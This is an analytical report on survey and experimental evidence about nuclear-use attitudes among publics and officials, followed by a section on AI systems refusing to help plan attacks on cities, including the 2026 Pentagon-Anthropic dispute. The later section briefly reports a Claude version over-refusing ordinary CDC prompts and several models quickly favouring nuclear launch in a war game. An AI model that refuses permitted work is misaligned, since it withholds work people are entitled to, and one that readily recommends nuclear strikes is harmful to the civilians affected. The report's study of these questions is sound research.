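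A much larger survey suggests the opposite. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) reports a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. In every country, a majority approved of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on one of its allies. Across the whole sample, 53 percent approved even if the attack on the ally was conventional, which would make the United States the first to use nuclear weapons.

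How the question was asked can explain part of the conflict. Allison, Herzog and Ko's respondents read an alert about missiles from a particular enemy, while the 24-country survey asked about an unnamed adversary. It is easier to approve of America keeping its promises in general than to approve of a nuclear war with North Korea, particularly for someone who lives in Seoul. Among Americans, the gap between the Chicago Council's 44 percent and a majority a year later is harder to explain, because the two questions were fairly similar. The first poll came a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, when a nuclear war over NATO may have seemed unusually likely. Responses to the emergency alerts are probably a better guide to opinion in a crisis than answers to either general question, but nobody has tested how people answer during a real one.

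### Favouring both the bomb and its abolition

Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog designed their survey to test whether people divide into supporters of deterrence and supporters of disarmament. They gave each respondent two scores from zero to three. The deterrence score counted approval of American nuclear use after a nuclear attack on an ally, approval of it after a conventional attack, and approval of the respondent's own country building nuclear weapons or adding to its arsenal. The disarmament score counted support for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, support for a smaller American arsenal, and strong disagreement that nuclear use can be morally justified.

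In each of the 24 countries, most people scored at least one point on both scales. Strong majorities everywhere supported the ban treaty, including about 75 percent in countries that rely on the American nuclear umbrella. Yet in a third of the countries, a majority also wanted their government to acquire nuclear weapons or build more of them. In South Korea the figure was 69 percent, even though *Under the Umbrella* found low support there for nuclear retaliation. Many South Koreans seem to want their country to have nuclear weapons more than they want anyone to use them.

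People's moral views didn't determine what they would accept in a war, either. Across the sample, 65 percent disagreed at least somewhat that using nuclear weapons can be moral, but 53 percent approved of using them to answer a conventional attack. At least 18 percent must therefore have approved of nuclear use despite disagreeing that it can be moral. Carpenter and Montgomery also found that a sizeable group supported something they had called wrong.

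The two scores probably exaggerate how inconsistent people's views are. Someone who backs the ban treaty and would also retaliate after a nuclear attack gets a point on each scale, but it is consistent to want every country to disarm and to want protection until they do. YouGov's 2025 poll found that 56 percent of Americans thought nuclear-armed countries should get rid of their weapons only if all of them did. The researchers themselves say the two sets of views need not conflict, and suggest that some people may see disarmament as the long-term goal and deterrence as the way to survive in the meantime.

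The scoring is also a problem because five of the six points go to people who approve of whatever the question proposes. A respondent who said yes to everything would get three points for deterrence and two for disarmament, and would be placed in the group with the most conflicting views. The researchers dropped inattentive respondents and found the same pattern among people with graduate degrees and people who work in policy, so careless answers could explain some of the pattern but are unlikely to explain all of it.

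### What kind of arsenal people want

Americans are much more united on having the ability to retaliate than on using it. In February 2019, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides, then asked whether the U.S. arsenal should, at a minimum, be able to survive an all-out surprise attack with enough weapons left for a "major nuclear strike", destructive enough that no country could see an advantage in attacking. Eighty-five percent agreed, including 79 percent of Democrats.

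People can support that requirement without supporting the strike itself, because they may want the threat to exist so that nobody has to carry it out. Many Americans think of the arsenal this way. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Do Nukes Make the US Safer?*, 46 percent gave the country's ability to retaliate as the main reason that no one had attacked it with nuclear weapons, but only 47 percent thought that the arsenal made the country safer.

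The public wants the ability to hit back but has few fixed demands beyond that. In the 2019 survey, 61 percent were willing to phase out land-based missiles, although 28 percent wanted more warheads on submarines and bombers to compensate. A plurality of 49 percent thought that a minimum retaliatory force was enough and that the country did not need to be able to answer every kind of nuclear attack with a similar weapon. Yet two-thirds favoured putting low-yield weapons on submarines so that the United States could answer a Russian attack with a similar weapon, according to the Program for Public Consultation. Opinion about particular weapons evidently depends a good deal on how their purpose is described.

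The same is true of the size of the arsenal. Verasight's *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans favoured expansion in March 2026, 32 percent opposed it and 20 percent were neutral. But the question began with the statement that many experts believe China is rapidly expanding its arsenal and will have more than 1,000 weapons by 2030, and continued, "Given this, do you support or oppose expanding the US nuclear arsenal?"

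Four months earlier, when YouGov asked without any such introduction, 49 percent approved of cutting the number of American nuclear weapons and 25 percent disapproved. Support for cuts had grown by seven points since 2016. In the 24-country survey, 34 percent of Americans wanted a bigger arsenal.

The sentence about China probably explains much of the difference between the two American polls. Other factors may also have contributed, since one poll asked about cuts and the other about growth, and Verasight began its interviews a week after the United States went to war with Iran. The 40 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of how people respond to news of a Chinese build-up, but it doesn't show that Americans want more nuclear weapons regardless of what other countries do.

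Voters also distinguish between first use and retaliation when asked who should decide. In August 2024, 69 percent told the Maryland researchers that they favored a law requiring Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first. The law would still let the president answer a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. A year later, when YouGov offered three options, 42 percent said a president should always need congressional approval, 34 percent would make an exception for retaliation, and 11 percent would never require it.

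### The commitment trap

In a 2000 article, Scott Sagan argued that American presidents' own threats could lead them to use nuclear weapons. The United States had long left open whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with a nuclear one. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that he would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker used public opinion as part of the threat, warning that Americans would demand revenge and that the country had the means to take it.

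Sagan worried about what he called the commitment trap. If the enemy attacked despite the threat, even a president who had preferred a conventional response all along would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons, to avoid looking weak at home and abroad.

Researchers tested the part of the argument about voters on 1,001 American adults. Respondents read that intelligence agencies expected a North Korean chemical attack. In one version, a fictional President Smith announced the danger but made no threat. In another, he promised an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table. In a third, he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. In every version, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons,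 and respondents rated his handling of the crisis.

Political scientists call the support that a leader loses by making a threat and then backing down an audience cost. Here it is

audience cost = *A*(no threat, conventional response) − *A*(threat, conventional response),

where *A* is the president's approval. If Sagan is right about voters, the cost should be positive after a vague threat, and a president who made one should do better by using nuclear weapons than by holding back.

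Neither prediction held. Respondents who had read the vague threat approved of the conventional response about as much as those who had read no threat, and they approved of the nuclear response less than of the conventional one. Approval did fall significantly if Smith used conventional weapons after an explicit nuclear threat. But neither kind of threat made respondents themselves more likely to want a nuclear strike.

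People seem to have understood that "all options" in the vague threat included nuclear weapons, but they didn't hold the president to it. When the researchers asked 151 other people how likely various responses were after each announcement, this group rated nuclear use about equally likely after the vague threat and the explicit one.

This is fairly good news for a president who wants to hold back, although the test made restraint easy to accept. Smith still attacked North Korea, so nobody had to judge a leader who did nothing. He was also responding to a chemical attack. Voters might be less forgiving of a president who promised nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack, lost a city and then sent conventional bombers.

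A president could also fall into the trap even if voters would not punish restraint, because the president may wrongly believe that they would. Allies and enemies are watching too, and they may care more than voters do about whether the United States does what it said. And if voters don't punish a president for backing down from a vague threat, an enemy has less reason to take the threat seriously.

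### What officials do with a poll

A president's advisers could restrain a nuclear decision even if the public wanted a strike. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) starts from the finding that public support for nuclear use is high and easy to change, and suggests that non-use may therefore depend on elites. Logan attributes the gap between elites and the public partly to most people knowing little about nuclear weapons and seldom thinking about them. But officials' restraint would be a weaker safeguard if they changed their advice when a poll showed public support for a strike.

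*Atomic Responsiveness*, an experiment by Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Stephen Herzog and Marek Vranka, tested this on people closer to government than the usual survey respondent. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, along with 420 American and 406 British government employees who worked on policy. The employees came from Prolific, the online platform that also supplied the public sample for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. Peace Research Center Prague summarises the results in *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

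Each participant played the national security adviser to the president or prime minister and read three secret memos. In the first, Iran has fired missiles carrying nerve agents at American or British bases, killing 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians, after the president or prime minister had publicly threatened a nuclear response. The leader can attack key military sites in Iran with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear missiles are more likely to destroy the chemical weapons but would do more collateral damage. According to the memo, the government is divided.

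In the second memo, North Korea has fired two nuclear missiles, one at an American or British aircraft carrier group and one at the South Korean port of Busan. The strikes have killed 4,100 of the participant's own troops and 38,500 South Koreans, most of them civilians. The choice is again between nuclear and conventional attacks on military sites. In the third memo, Pakistan has dropped four small nuclear bombs on Indian forces in Kashmir, and participants estimate how India's prime minister will respond.

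Only the public opinion poll varied between versions of each memo. In the Iran memo, some government employees read that 81 percent of citizens supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 percent opposed it. The other two memos used nearly the same figures. About a third of the employees saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups.

| Percent answering "likely" when the poll opposed and supported nuclear use | US employees | UK employees | UK parliamentarians |
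|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: would advise nuclear use | 34 to 57 | 26 to 42 | 19 to 35 |
| Iran: own leader would prefer nuclear use | 48 to 67 | 37 to 59 | 23 to 36 |
| India: prime minister would prefer nuclear use | 61 to 82 | 58 to 83 | 64 to 77 |

Public support raised officials' willingness to advise nuclear first use against Iran by 16 to 23 percentage points. Among the American employees, it raised the share willing to do so from a minority to a majority. The effects were clearly statistically significant in both employee samples and just missed the usual threshold among parliamentarians, which is unsurprising in such a small sample. Similar experiments on conventional operations had found effects of 15 to 19 points among Israeli legislators, British parliamentarians and American military officers. Officials don't seem to treat nuclear weapons as an exception on which the public should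 have no say.

Participants also expected their leader to follow public opinion. That expectation could affect what advisers do even when their own views are fixed. An official who opposes a strike but expects the leader to order one because it is popular might start recruiting allies against it, while a supporter might circulate the poll.

### Weaker evidence on retaliation

After the North Korean nuclear attack, more participants favoured a nuclear response to begin with, and the poll made less difference. Public support raised willingness to advise a nuclear response by 9 to 11 points, but the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Public support also made these employees significantly more likely to expect the prime minister to retaliate. Among Americans, both effects were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The parliamentarians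 showed no clear pattern in what they expected of their leader.

One possible reason is that officials see retaliation as a strategic matter that existing doctrine already covers, so voters have less to add. They may also think destroying North Korea's remaining weapons is the most urgent task. Or they may assume that the public will want revenge after a nuclear attack, whatever an earlier poll found.

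An effect of 10 points would have been hard to detect in these experiments, so the results don't show that public opinion matters little for retaliation. About 140 employees saw each poll. By the formula in the first section, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 12 points between two groups of that size, and about 19 points between the groups of parliamentarians. The researchers' own tests used the full seven-point answer scale but were only somewhat more sensitive. Even the drop among the Americans from 23 points in the Iran scenario to about 10 in the Korean one might be due to chance.

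The polls in the memos were also much more lopsided than real ones. A swing of about 62 points, from 81 percent against a strike to 81 percent in favour, shifted advice on Iran by 16 to 23 points. If the effect is proportional to the swing, a more realistic swing of 10 points would change the advice of only three or four officials in a hundred. That could still change the outcome of a closely divided meeting, but it falls far short of the public making the decision.

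Few of the participants would ever advise a president on a nuclear strike. They had no colleagues to argue with, no intelligence to check and no career at stake. A real adviser might fear voters more than they did, or might consider a prewar poll irrelevant once thousands of people had died. Every version of the Iran memo also included a public nuclear threat, so some participants may have read the poll as a sign of how angry voters would be if the leader backed down. The commitment trap experiment suggests that officials could overestimate that anger, at least if the threat had been vague.

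### Public support and credible threats

The India scenario produced the study's most consistent result. When a poll showed that Indians supported nuclear use, participants in all three samples were significantly more likely to expect India's prime minister to want nuclear retaliation. The increase ranged from 13 to 25 points. American officials and British parliamentarians therefore thought a poll would influence an Indian leader's decision to retaliate, but gave little sign of expecting it to influence their own. They may think foreign leaders are more easily swayed by voters, though the two scenarios differ in too many other ways to prove this.

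If observers reason like this, public opinion can affect deterrence without changing a leader's mind. An enemy who thinks voters would back a nuclear response has more reason to expect one. Conversely, the Chicago Council warned, based on its own polls, that American reluctance to use nuclear weapons for allies could weaken the threat that protects them.

Governments already act as though public opinion on nuclear weapons matters. NATO has a campaign to "raise the nuclear IQ" of its publics, partly so that they will support its deterrent and not panic at Russian threats. Many of Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 have appeared only in Russian-language media, which suggests that they were meant for Russians. Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons published a critique of *Atomic Responsiveness*. *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective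 Reading*, a reply by the study's co-author Herzog, defends it.

The case for cultivating public support as a deterrent has weak points. Even when 82 percent of Indians opposed nuclear use, around three in five participants expected the prime minister to want it, so the threat was fairly credible without public support. The participants were also judging someone else's war, and an enemy deciding whether to attack may focus more on missiles and military plans than on polls. India is a democracy, and nobody has shown that officials in Russia, China or North Korea would give polls the same weight. A public that has learned to favour nuclear use could also push its government toward first use, where *Atomic Responsiveness* found the larger effects.

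### Retaliation against cities

The surveys provide much less evidence on whether people want retaliation to hit civilians. Both options in the North Korea memo were attacks on military sites. The YouGov and Chicago Council polls and the 24-country survey specified no target. The Maryland question was about a force capable of a "major" strike, which could mean one that destroyed an enemy's army, missiles and government or one that burned its cities.

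The limited evidence is mixed. In the Iran scenario, about half of Americans have been willing to destroy an Iranian city to save American soldiers, and they would probably be no less willing after losing an American city. Highly punitive people would presumably be even more willing.

On the other hand, a large majority of UMass Amherst's respondents said that another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal, and the majority was just as large among those with military training. "Never" should include retaliation, though many respondents may not have had it in mind. Haworth, Sagan and Valentino came closest to asking directly whom to target when they asked about deterring Kim Jong Un, and most people chose to target the leader rather than the population.

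So politicians face strong and steady pressure to keep a force that can strike back, and would face some pressure to use it if an enemy attacked the United States with nuclear weapons. Neither is a demand to kill civilians, since a government could meet the public's stated wishes with plans that target only military forces and leaders. But many of those targets are in or near cities, so a large attack on them could still kill a great many people.

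## What these attitudes could mean for AI that refuses indiscriminate attacks

AI increasingly helps planners choose targets in or near cities. The United States reportedly used it to select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, *Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). A government that wanted to destroy a city might therefore ask an AI system to help plan the attack, and developers could build the system to refuse. AI refusal here means that a system won't help with orders its developers built it to treat as forbidden, such as a deliberate attack on civilians.

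An AI's refusal to help with indiscriminate attacks is a safeguard that public support for nuclear strikes could put at risk. Suppose an enemy kills thousands of Americans and a frightened public supports destroying an enemy city. The president follows public opinion and orders the strike, but the military's AI system refuses to help. The refusal becomes a political liability, and the government presses the developer to remove the safeguard.

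The early steps of this story have some experimental support. About half of Americans chose to destroy an Iranian city when the only alternative was losing 20,000 soldiers, although fewer did when they had another option. Officials were more willing to advise nuclear first use when a poll showed that a large majority of the public favoured it. Outside experiments, a government has pressed a developer over limits on military AI. Evidence is missing for the middle of the story, because the polls discussed below asked whether companies should limit military AI or whether humans should control it, and their published results don't show how voters would react to a system that refused an order.

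### Attitudes to military AI in nine countries

In January 2026, Jungherr and his co-authors surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the AI.

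| | Supports a human decision | Acts with a human in the loop | Acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies targets for future air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the other uses, and the fully autonomous weapon lowest of all. Even so, that weapon's average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The survey described it as a defence system, and an offensive weapon would probably have been rated lower.

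In all six cases the AI does what the military wants, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about refusal, but they give some idea of who might object to it. People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of its military use, and hawkish people were somewhat more supportive. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support, although it did predict lower ratings for the autonomous weapon. An AI system that helped with an attack on a city would more likely suggest targets to a human than fire by itself, so opponents of "killer robots" might not think to defend a system that refused to help.

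Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive. One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous want their own army to have it. If so, a frightening attack could increase demand for military AI that obeys. This is a guess, because nobody in the survey read about an attack and the link between perceived risk and support is only a correlation.

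### Soldiers who say they would refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders, but they already have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful ones. In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst asked 750 veterans and active-duty personnel what they would do if ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. Forty-four percent said they would comply and 42 percent said they would refuse, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*. The other 14 percent often wrote that they would ask for clarification, protest up the chain of command or resign.

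Some of this last group said their answer would depend on whether the enemy had used a nuclear weapon first or whether they trusted the president's motives. Others might find it harder to refuse after an attack on their own country, with a superior officer waiting for an answer. The share who would really disobey is probably lower than the 42 percent.

Only 32 percent of the same respondents thought the president should keep the sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Forty-seven percent wanted to permit nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21 percent wanted to rule it out. UMass Amherst reports that in the lab's 2024 survey, 55 percent of military-trained respondents and 56 percent of the general public wanted much stricter conditions for a launch. Many people with military training are therefore comfortable with someone being able to stop a president. They might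 accept an AI system in that role, or they might think only a person should have it.

If two in five officers refuse an order, a commander can look for one of the others. Copies of the same AI model would tend to refuse together, so the restraint would be stronger while it lasted. But that restraint would also be easier to remove, because a government would need to change or replace only one model instead of persuading thousands of officers.

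### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest case of pressure on a developer is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

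In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to blacklist the company as a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

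Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, not AI refusals or rules against attacking civilians. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military was using the model. The closest thing to an AI refusal in the court's account is a minor episode from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. Developers evidently do loosen refusals for a government customer with a good reason, without any political fight.

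A hypothetical nuclear attack came up in the talks. A defence official said that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile launched at the United States, and that Amodei had replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Shooting down a missile would save civilians, so a rule against indiscriminate attacks wouldn't forbid it. But the story shows that officials feared a company or its software could get in the way when they had only minutes to act.

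The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. In August, the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas described the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing, he had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected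 the full court to grant one.

Katsas's reasoning matters more for AI refusal than the contract terms do. The district court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. That finding addresses concerns about sabotage by the company but not about the model itself, because a model that has learned to refuse can do so without instruction from its developer. If the appeals court's view stands, a government could treat a built-in refusal as a security risk and stop buying the product.

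### Officials pressed while voters leaned the other way

Two polls measured public opinion in the weeks around the blacklisting. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for a technology policy think tank, covered 1,976 adults on February 25. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covered 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12.

| Question | For the company or its limits (percent) | For the government or full access (percent) |
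|---|---|---|
| May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? (Morning Consult) | 53 | 29 |
| Was penalising Anthropic overreach, or necessary? (Morning Consult, people aware of the dispute) | 50 | 35 |
| Who decides if a company objects to a military use? (Change Research) | 42 | 17 |
| Which side do you agree with? (Change Research) | 47 | 31 |

Asked who should decide, another 23 percent wanted the company and the military to work out a compromise. Some consumers took the company's side too. In the week after the blacklisting, Claude overtook ChatGPT in American app downloads for the first time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

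Voters seem unlikely to be the source of the pressure on Anthropic. Fifty-six percent of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Hegseth said the president and "the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, but the Pentagon's written case against Anthropic was about trust and control. In it, the Pentagon even complained that the company was using the negotiations for public relations.

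These polls are weaker evidence of public support for AI refusal than their totals suggest. Morning Consult asked about limits on domestic surveillance and weapons together, while Change Research described Anthropic's rules more loosely, as limits on military use meant to prevent misuse. Someone could support Anthropic out of concern for their own privacy and care very little about civilians in an enemy city. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also combined the two issues when it found that about three-quarters of Americans favour limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Appeals to Americans' own safety have proved more persuasive than appeals to the rights of foreigners, so a refusal that protected only foreigners would probably be less popular.

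The party split is another reason for caution. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78 to 4 percent and independents by 60 to 17, but Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. Republicans have also been about twice as likely as Democrats to choose a nuclear strike on Mashhad. The people most willing to destroy a city may be the least willing to let a company or its software refuse to help. But neither poll measured both attitudes in the same people, and many Republicans may have sided with Hegseth only to support their own administration.

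Change Research's poll of voters in the second week of the war with Iran shows that being at war doesn't by itself turn most people against limits on military AI. But the United States had started that war and most of the public opposed it, so the poll didn't test how people would feel after losing a city.

The full chain may be unlikely. If each of its four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, an attack on the United States would set off the whole sequence about one time in sixteen. But governments don't have to wait for voters. In 2026 officials pressed AI developers with no strike in prospect and most of the public paying little attention. Officials also told reporters that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, so the Pentagon could replace a developer that wouldn't change its terms.

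### Whose wishes should prevail

Supporters of the Pentagon's position think an elected government, not a company, should make decisions about war. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argues that corporate terms of service should not override lawful military missions. One Change Research respondent compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids people to use its forks with the right hand. The appeals court also thought weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

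This is a serious argument, and it applies to AI refusal as well as to contracts. Nobody elects the people who decide what a model will refuse, and they could make mistakes. Soldiers might die if a system mistook a lawful attack for an unlawful one and refused to help.

The law of war already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so "all lawful uses" would not, if read literally, include help with destroying a city to frighten its government. It is harder to settle who decides what is lawful. President Truman called Hiroshima a military base, and a future administration's lawyers could describe a city in much the same way. An AI system that accepted any official's word on the law would never refuse an attack that an administration had decided to justify.

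Defenders of limits also point out that restraint is needed most when the public is angry, so a safeguard that gives way whenever a majority wants revenge would fail when it is needed. At calmer times, most people agree that attacking civilians is wrong, and they become less willing to bomb a city when reminded of that principle. On this view, AI refusal would hold people to a principle they already accept.

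The democratic argument against letting an AI refuse orders seems weak when the stated purpose is to kill civilians, because refusing blocks only what the government may not lawfully do. The argument is much stronger when the target is a headquarters in a crowded district, since someone has to judge whether the expected deaths are out of proportion to the military gain, and the law leaves that judgement to commanders. An AI that refused only orders of the first kind would be easier to defend in court and to voters.

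The rule would also have more legitimacy if it came from a legislature. Many of the Change Research respondents who rejected the listed answers called for Congress to intervene. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, compared with 14 percent for the military and 14 percent for AI companies.

### Human control can cut both ways

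Seventy-nine percent of Morning Consult's respondents said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Both opponents of autonomous weapons and opponents of AI refusal can cite this figure. If a president has made the final decision and the software won't help, some voters will feel that a machine has overruled a human. Others will see no conflict, since the president can still give the order to people. The poll doesn't show how many of the 79 percent would take each view.

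Governments' promises about nuclear weapons are ambiguous in the same way. They rule out a machine launching a nuclear weapon by itself, but leave open whether a machine may decline to help a human launch one. The United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024. During the Anthropic dispute, a senior defence official told reporters that this was still American policy and that nobody was considering giving the decision to AI.

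Today's models might not refuse such attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all quickly favoured launching in a recent nuclear war game at King's College London. A model's recommendation to strike could influence a president even if a human makes the final decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was involved in the Pentagon's earlier AI work with Google, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said that such models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). That unreliability is a reason not to trust a model either to carry out an attack or to refuse one.

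### Would refusal weaken deterrence?

A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it. An enemy that thought American software might refuse to launch could have less to fear. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the opposite case, a machine that launches without human approval.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked Britons to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but left the launch decision to humans. In another, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by 13 points. In a second public experiment,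 with about 1,060 people and less pointed wording, automation again made the threat more believable.

The 117 members of parliament in a third experiment reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether a human or a computer was in charge, but were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with a machine, or thought backing down would be easier to explain.

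By analogy, an AI system that might refuse to carry out a strike could make a threat somewhat less frightening. But the experiments compared a human decision with an automatic one, and AI refusal would leave the human decision in place, since a president could still order a strike through officers who didn't use the system. The effect should also be small if the system refused only indiscriminate attacks, because the military could still threaten missile bases, armies and leaders.

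A more practical danger is that an enemy could learn what triggers a refusal and exploit it, for instance by moving headquarters into apartment blocks. Armies that obey the law already face this problem. Software might make it worse, because an enemy could test a similar model thousands of times to learn exactly which attacks it will refuse.

### An experiment that would test the chain

Researchers could test the missing middle step with a fairly ordinary survey experiment. Everyone would read that the president has ordered a nuclear strike on an enemy city. Half would read that the enemy has just killed 3,000 people in an American city and threatens to do it again. The other half would read that the enemy has not attacked the United States and poses no immediate threat to it. Researchers would also vary whether an AI planning system or a human officer refuses to help. Respondents would then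 say whether they approve of the strike and of the refusal, and whether the government should make sure that future systems or officers carry out such orders.

Let *R* be the share who want to end such refusals. The chain predicts that fear raises *R* when an AI system refuses. To find out whether people are less forgiving of software than of officers, researchers would calculate

*D* = (*R*(fear, AI) − *R*(calm, AI)) − (*R*(fear, officer) − *R*(calm, officer)).

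A positive *D* would mean that fear turns people against AI refusal more than against human refusal. With *n* people in each of the four groups and answers near one half, the standard error of *D* is √(1/*n*). The researchers would need about 780 people per group, or just over 3,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. Detecting only the effect of fear on attitudes to AI refusal would take about 390 per group.

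Half the sample should judge the refusal before the strike, because people who have just endorsed a strike may condemn the refusal just to stay consistent. An extra group could read about a system that wrongly refuses a lawful attack on a military base. If respondents condemned both refusals equally, they would be objecting to any software that disobeys orders, and limiting the rule to clear cases of indiscriminate attack would do little to protect it from public opposition.

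A second experiment would test whether poll results change the advice of officials who work on defence policy. Some would read that 60 percent of voters want the AI's refusal removed, some that 60 percent want to keep it, and some would see no poll. Each official would then advise the government on whether to demand that the refusal be removed. If officials who saw no poll recommended this as often as those who read that voters wanted it, changing public opinion would do little to protect AI refusal.
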